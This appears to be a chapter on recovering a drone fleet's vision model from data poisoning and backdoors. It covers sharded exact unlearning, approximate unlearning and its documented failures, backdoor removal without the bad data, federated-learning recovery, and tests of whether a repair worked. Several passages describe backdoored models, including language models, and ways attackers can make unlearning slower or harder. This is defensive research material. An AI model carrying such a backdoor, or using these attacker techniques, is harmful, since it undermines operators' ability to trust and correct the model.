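### Exact unlearning with shards

In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to remove data completely with less computation, called sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated (SISA) training. The operator divides the data into shards, with each recording in only one, and trains a separate model on each shard. The operator adds each shard's data one slice at a time and saves the model's parameters before adding the next slice. To classify a picture, the system runs all the models and uses the majority result.

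To remove a recording, the operator retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from the parameters saved before the slice with that recording was added. If there are 20 equal shards and the poison is confined to one, the operator retrains one model on 5 per cent of the data. Slicing saves more work if the poison is recent. With 50 slices in each of those shards, removing one example from the last slice of a shard takes about 1/510 of the original training. If the example is equally likely to be in any slice, slicing reduces the retraining work by at most a third on average.

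The saving nearly disappears if the poison is scattered. At ten recordings per release, the altered site would contribute 60 in six releases. If the operator assigns recordings to shards at random, the chance that a particular shard receives none of the 60 is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 per cent. The expected number of affected shards is

20 × (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) ≈ 19.

The operator would have to retrain almost everything. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that the benefit of sharding ends when deletions exceed three times the number of shards, or 60 deletions for 20 shards.

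Sending all the recordings of one garden to the same shard solves this problem for a single altered site. The operator should assign each garden to a random shard, so that every model trains on a mixture of districts. If the whole lakeside district went to one shard, the only model trained on many ponds would be outvoted by the other 19. Grouping by garden doesn't help with a compromised drone that made one recording in each of 60 gardens, since those recordings would affect about 19 shards. Grouping by drone would keep them in one shard but would scatter the recordings of an altered site. For a delivery fleet, grouping by garden is probably better, because putting an object on a lawn is much easier than taking over a drone.

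In the SISA tests, both the speedup and the loss of accuracy depended heavily on the task. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, removing eight examples from a set of shopping records was 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and removing 18 from pictures of house numbers was 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs, removing 39 examples was only 1.36 times faster, and the share of pictures with the right label among the model's five best guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points.

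Starting every shard's model from one already trained on other images greatly reduced this loss of accuracy. But poison in that shared starting model would affect every shard, and so would a consistent error by a shared labelling model.

Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA for privacy and left poisoning outside their scope. For a drone, the vote is itself a useful defence, since one poisoned model can change the result only when the others are almost evenly split. However, the drone must run 20 models on every picture, which may be too much for a small onboard computer. Voting also works only for some tasks. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) needed other ways to combine models that produced totals or new data instead of categories. A drone whose models estimate distances might use the median of their estimates.

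### Approximate unlearning and the 2024 finding

Approximate unlearning changes the existing model instead of replacing it. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training updates on the bad examples, so the model gets worse at reproducing their labels. Another method continues ordinary training on the remaining good data. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) weakens the parameters that matter much more to the bad examples than to the rest of the data.

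Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and a small language model. They made the task easy by giving each method a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10 per cent of the computing used for the original training. No method removed every kind of poison.

Some repair methods worked well against one kind of poison. When poison had lowered the image classifier's general accuracy to 69.6 per cent, further training on good data raised it to 86.7 per cent, close to the 89.2 per cent from full retraining. But the same method usually failed against targeted poison, which changed the answer only for chosen pictures. Gradient ascent reduced the effect of targeted poison in the image classifier but not in the language model. In the test of general accuracy, it left the classifier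 guessing at random.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they checked on simpler models. Poisoned examples move the parameters further than ordinary ones do, so undoing the change takes more steps than the budget allows. They also move the parameters in directions that clean examples hardly affect. If the trigger is a person holding an umbrella overhead and no clean picture shows one, further training on clean pictures is unlikely to change the model's response to umbrellas much.

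Later studies mostly support the finding. *MUBox* (2025) gave unlearning methods the full list of poisoned images in a standard image dataset. With 2,500 flipped labels, five methods worked well. Four others restored accuracy on the affected categories, but the model still repeated many of the false labels. With 5,000 flipped labels, one of those four gave the best balance of accuracy and removal. Operators therefore cannot assume that a method that worked on one poisoned dataset will work on theirs.

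*Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", accepts the 2024 result. It recommends poisoning as a test that shows whether a model's behaviour has changed, not just whether it has stopped repeating deleted material. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) found that traces can remain even when the deleted data was clean. Unlearned models recognised slightly altered copies of deleted examples more often than retrained models did.

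The case for approximate unlearning is strongest when the operator has found only some of the poisoned data, because retraining then fails. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, SSD removed a simple backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10 per cent of the manipulated data. Schoepf and Foster's improved version of SSD reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 per cent. However, Pawelczyk and colleagues found that SSD did not remove their subtler poisons, even when all the poisoned data had been identified. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing methods get worse quickly when the operator has found less than 80 per cent of the bad data. SSD's success with 10 per cent may therefore depend on how simple that backdoor was.

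*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) used gradient ascent on about 1,000 poisoned examples to repair a text-summarising model. This took an encouraging 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor and hardly changed the quality of the summaries. The method relies on a clear difference between the model's errors on poisoned and clean examples, which an attacker could try to reduce. *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that an attacker can also design data to make some kinds of unlearning slower.

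For a drone's onboard model, unlearning rarely saves enough time to justify the doubt it leaves about the repair. If full training takes two days and the first stage of the release takes ten, the repair takes 12 days. Cutting the training time by 90 per cent would shorten it to just over ten. The fleet can fly with the old model in the meantime, and the operator already retrains every six weeks. Unlearning makes more sense for a large cloud model that takes weeks to train, provided the operator checks its labels afterwards.

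### Removing a backdoor without the bad data

Sometimes the operator has no list of bad recordings, perhaps because it bought a trained model from a supplier. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) divides the repair methods for this case into two groups. Methods in the first group identify suspect neurons, the small computing units of a network, and remove or retrain them. One method picks neurons that stay inactive on clean pictures, since these may respond only to the trigger. Methods in the second group retrain the model in special ways without looking for particular neurons.

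These methods need much less information than unlearning, but the repair can be superficial, and backdoors returned in tests by Zhu and colleagues. Their own method creates altered images meant to resemble triggered ones and trains the model to classify them correctly. They argue that the correction must act on the same features as the backdoor without affecting the clean task, which fits the explanation that clean examples hardly affect the poisoned parameters. The attack success rate stayed low even after attempts to revive the backdoor. This result is promising, but the operator needs a small set of data it knows to be clean.

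*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) presents a method for removing backdoors from language models, but it works only once someone has identified the trigger. *ODPure* (2026) studies object detectors, which are closer to what a drone needs, and found that methods for cleaning the input pictures of simple classifiers do not transfer well to them. Weak changes to a picture leave the trigger working, while strong ones destroy the detail needed to find several objects. Blurring disrupted triggers far more than changing the contrast did, so *ODPure* combines several kinds of image damage. This could protect a drone during a repair, but it leaves the backdoor in the model.

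### Recovering a model that drones trained together

In federated learning, the server never receives the drones' recordings, so it cannot delete the bad ones. It has to remove the influence of particular drones from the model instead. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) notes that the server may not know in which round the attack began, so it may have no clean version of the model to return to. Retraining from scratch without the malicious drones avoids this problem, but every honest drone has to repeat all its training.

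FedRecover also starts again, but the server estimates most of the honest updates itself. During the original training, it stores the shared model and every drone's update from each round. In the recovery, it calculates

estimated update ≈ old update + H × (recovered model − old model),

where H approximates how a drone's update changes when the shared model changes. Errors build up, so the server sometimes asks the drones for real updates. In the main tests, it did so in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, the last five rounds, and whenever an estimate looked abnormally large. Without the abnormal cases, that makes about 222 of 2,000 rounds, a saving of 89 per cent.

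In a test with handwritten digits, 40 of 100 participants were malicious and their backdoor worked every time. FedRecover reduced the attack success rate to 1 per cent and the error rate on ordinary digits to 7 per cent, the same as training from scratch, and saved the participants 88 per cent of the work. It usually still matched training from scratch when the server failed to identify some attackers. The mathematical guarantee relies on assumptions that may not hold for neural networks, so these tests are the main evidence.

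The server needs a lot of storage. For a model with 5 million four-byte parameters, each update takes 20 megabytes, so 100 drones sending updates for 2,000 rounds would produce 4 terabytes. That is affordable, but the server has to see and keep individual updates, which conflicts with secure aggregation. An intruder who reached the stored updates might also learn something about people's gardens. The honest drones must still have their old recordings when the server requests real updates.

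*Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) reduces the storage by keeping only selected history and restarting from an earlier model that the attackers had not greatly affected. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) describes another recovery method that uses stored history, working on one window of training rounds at a time. This method cannot recover the model if the server detects an attacker in the first window, because it has no earlier reference. An operator should therefore keep a trusted starting model that no drone has influenced.

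### Evidence that a repair worked

If the operator knows the trigger, it can rebuild the altered site on a test range and fly a drone with the repaired model past it. It can also repeat the test by Zhu and colleagues by training a copy of the model on a few poisoned examples to see how quickly the fault returns. If the fault appears faster than it does in a model that was never poisoned, this suggests that traces of the poisoning remain.

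If the trigger is unknown, tests of the finished model cannot rule out a backdoor, and some common checks are misleading. A membership test uses a model's errors to infer whether the model was trained on a particular example. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that most of the models they had put through unlearning did well on the standard membership test but were still poisoned.

They devised a more sensitive check that an operator could prepare in advance. Before training, it adds faint random noise, ξ, to some images and keeps a copy of the noise. After removing those images from the model, it calculates for each one

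I = (g · ξ) / (ε‖g‖),

where ε is the strength of the noise and g describes how the model's error changes with small changes to the original image. If the model has kept no trace of the noise, the values of I average about zero. With 100 marked images, an average above 0.2 would be unlikely by chance and would show that the removal had failed.

A good result is less informative than a bad one, because the markers may disappear while the attacker's poison remains. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), a study of search tools for AI agents, researchers planted a second backdoor in a model that already had one, then trained the model to forget the second. The training removed that backdoor, but the original survived.

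Comparing models can help an operator find an unknown trigger if the fleet's recordings contain it. The operator retrains a model from trusted parameters on data from before the contamination, then replays old flights through both that model and version 31. If the two models often disagree about images that contain the same object, that object may be the trigger.

The strongest evidence therefore comes from the history of the repaired model. The operator should be able to show that the model started from trusted parameters, that its training data contained nothing from the suspect places, aircraft or labellers, and that the servers had not been compromised. A separate team can repeat the training from the same records on other computers. Random choices during training may prevent an exact match, so the team should fix those choices where it can and otherwise compare how the two models behave.

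If the records have a gap, nobody can show that the data from that period is clean. The safer repair is then to retrain on data from before the gap, add new recordings with checked labels, and keep the fleet out of conditions that the smaller dataset doesn't cover.
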